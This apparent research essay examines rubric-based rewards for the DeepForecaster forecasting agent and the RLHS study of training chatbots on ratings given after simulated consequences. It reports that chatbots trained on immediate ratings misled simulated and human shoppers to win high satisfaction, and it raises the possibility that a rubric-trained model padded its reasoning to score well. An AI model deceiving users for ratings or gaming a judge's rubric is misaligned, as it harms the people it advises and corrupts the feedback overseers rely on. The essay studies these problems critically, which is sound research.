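The data from Chai and colleagues support only a weaker claim than their conclusion that outcomes can't reveal errors in reasoning. Even if the 150 forecasts were independent and half contained errors, the comparison would usually miss a difference in accuracy of less than about 20 percentage points, and forecasts on the same question are not independent. Accuracy also doesn't measure all the harm these errors do. An agent that wrongly raises a forecast from 70% to 95% still picks the same outcome, but its Brier score will be much worse if that outcome doesn't happen.

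DeepForecaster searches the web and periodically condenses what it has found into notes. After each of these stages, an LLM judge scores its work on a rubric covering five areas:

- whether the searches looked for information that could change the forecast
- how well the agent checked its sources
- whether it considered other possibilities and evidence against its view
- whether the evidence justifies the probability and any change in it
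- whether the notes are accurate and keep conflicting evidence.

Each area has three criteria, worth 0 to 2 points each. The reward is the average score rescaled from 0 to 1, or −1 if the adviser made a serious error such as inventing a fact. If an adviser raised its estimate of a user's chance of winning from 60% to 90% after finding a second newspaper report of the same witness statement, it should lose points for treating the reports as independent evidence.

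The judge has instructions not to guess the outcome or make its own forecast. More importantly, the training questions were still unresolved, so neither the agent nor the judge could find the answer online. The agent also gets its reward immediately, rather than weeks or months later.

### When a rubric removes luck

Chai and colleagues prove that an ideal rubric would make training less noisy without changing its average direction. Let *R* be the final reward and *V* its expected value before a stage of the work. Training on the result credits the stage with *R* − *V*, while the ideal rubric credits it with *V′* − *V*, where *V′* is the expected reward after the stage.

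Suppose an adviser's next stage of research usually leaves users with an expected 70,000. This time the adviser reads the contract carefully and recommends a trial with an 80% chance of winning 100,000, which is worth 80,000 on average. An ideal rubric would credit the stage with 10,000. Training on the verdict would credit it with 30,000 after a win and −70,000 after a loss. The average credit is still 10,000 (0.8 × 30,000 − 0.2 × 70,000), but luck makes individual credits vary with a standard deviation of 40,000.

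For a whole stage, the theorem gives

variance with rubric = variance with result − E[‖z‖² × Var(R | known after the stage)]

The vector *z* points in the direction in which training would change the model to make its choices in that stage more likely, and ‖*z*‖ is its length. *Var(R | known after the stage)* measures the luck still to come after the stage. The rubric removes that luck, but not the luck in what the agent found during the stage.

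The theorem assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning its score equals the change in expected final reward. To score this way, a judge would have to know how much each piece of work improves the forecast, which is close to knowing the right probability. DeepForecaster's rubric doesn't ensure calibration. A careful search that barely changes the forecast can score as highly as one that finds the decisive clause. Chai and colleagues describe calibration as a theoretical target and don't test whether their scores meet it.

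They also show that an imperfect rubric can give a more accurate training signal than results if its error is small enough. Their condition applies to a single training signal, and averaging many signals changes the comparison. Suppose a rubric always overvalues a certain kind of advice by 5,000, while luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 40,000 to each result. By the same calculation as for the market's error, averaging more than 64 independent verdicts brings the standard deviation from luck below 5,000, but the rubric's error stays the same. A developer with a handful of results may therefore do better with the rubric, and one with thousands may do better with results.

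Training on a rubric also carries the risk that a model will learn to write what scores well, which Chang and colleagues warned about. DeepForecaster's responses became 14% to 24% longer during training, mostly because it wrote more reasoning. The model may have been working more carefully, or it may have written more because longer reasoning earned points.

### What 126 questions can show

The table gives DeepForecaster's Brier scores at each stage of development. The first test used 126 Polymarket questions over six days in 2026, and the second used 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. PPO is an older training method that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

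| Version | 126 Polymarket questions | 229 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With the note-taking tool | 0.193 | not tested |
| After learning from example forecasts | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |

On the Polymarket questions, the best version beat every outside model, including the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.153. A lead of 0.006 means little with only 126 questions. In the 2025 test by Turtel and colleagues, which had 1,265 questions, a difference of 0.011 between two models was barely statistically significant. With a tenth as many questions, the difference would need to be about three times as large, or roughly 0.03, to be significant. Some of the 126 questions may also depend on the same events, which would reduce the effective sample size.

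The total improvement of 0.074 over the original model is probably real, but most of it came before the rubric training. That training added 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO, and luck could easily produce either gain. The number of correct picks fell from 98 to 97. ForecastBench provides better evidence for the rubric, because the gain there with PPO, 0.041, is probably too large to be luck. When Chai and colleagues applied the rubric with PPO to the original model without the note-taking tool, its Polymarket score worsened from 0.221 to about 0.238, though this could also be luck.

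Neither test shows that rubrics train better forecasters than results do, because Chai and colleagues did not train a comparable version on results. The agents could also look up market prices, and the rubric gives credit for basing a probability on one. In one example, the agent explicitly used a high Polymarket price when it raised its forecast. The market scored 0.134 on the 126 questions, better than any of the models, so part of the improvement may come from the agents learning to rely on it.

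### Showing raters what happens next

Many companies train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people rate advice before they see its consequences, a model can earn high ratings by raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by showing raters simulated consequences of the advice before they rated it.

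The main experiment simulated an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The customer then buys one of the options or nothing. A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either straight after choosing or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons.

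The customer's true benefit was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. With immediate ratings, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit fell to −0.71. With ratings after the simulated consequences, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the true benefit was 0.18.

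A study with 200 people produced a similar result. Participants gave the two kinds of chatbot almost the same immediate rating, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.71 for the other. With the first chatbot, 64% of participants regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second.

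Luck had almost no part in these results. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so a disappointed buyer had usually received bad advice. The experiments show that consequences can expose false claims, but not what happens when good advice turns out badly by chance.

In the published procedure, the rater sees one simulated future for each piece of advice. The theory behind it concerns the average over all possible futures, which training approaches only by collecting many ratings. Liang and colleagues tested two versions, partial and oracle hindsight, which both show one future but differ in how much the rater learns about the products. In the settlement case, one in five simulated trials would end in a loss even though recommending the trial was good advice. A rater prone to outcome bias might then mark the advice down further.

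Comparing pairs of conversations can also turn this luck into a lasting bias. Suppose the user has a 55% chance of winning at trial. Winning would leave them 40,000 better off than settling, and losing would leave them 60,000 worse off, so the settlement is worth 5,000 more on average. One adviser recommends the trial and another the settlement, and the rater prefers whichever leaves the user with more money in the simulated future. The rater will prefer the advice to go to trial in 55% of comparisons, because these preferences don't record how much more money the user ends up with. Collecting more comparisons would make it look more certain that going to trial is the better advice, even though it is worse on average.

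A simulator could avoid this by showing the rater 100 futures for the same user, which no real case can provide. The rater would see about 55 wins and 45 losses and could compare the average of about 55,000 with the settlement. The rater would then be judging the advice by the simulator's odds, so those odds would need to be right. Liang and colleagues found that a weaker simulator still worked fairly well in the shop, with a true benefit of 0.12 instead of 0.18. But if a simulator put the user's chance of winning at 65% instead of 55%, the trial would look better than the settlement however many futures the rater saw.
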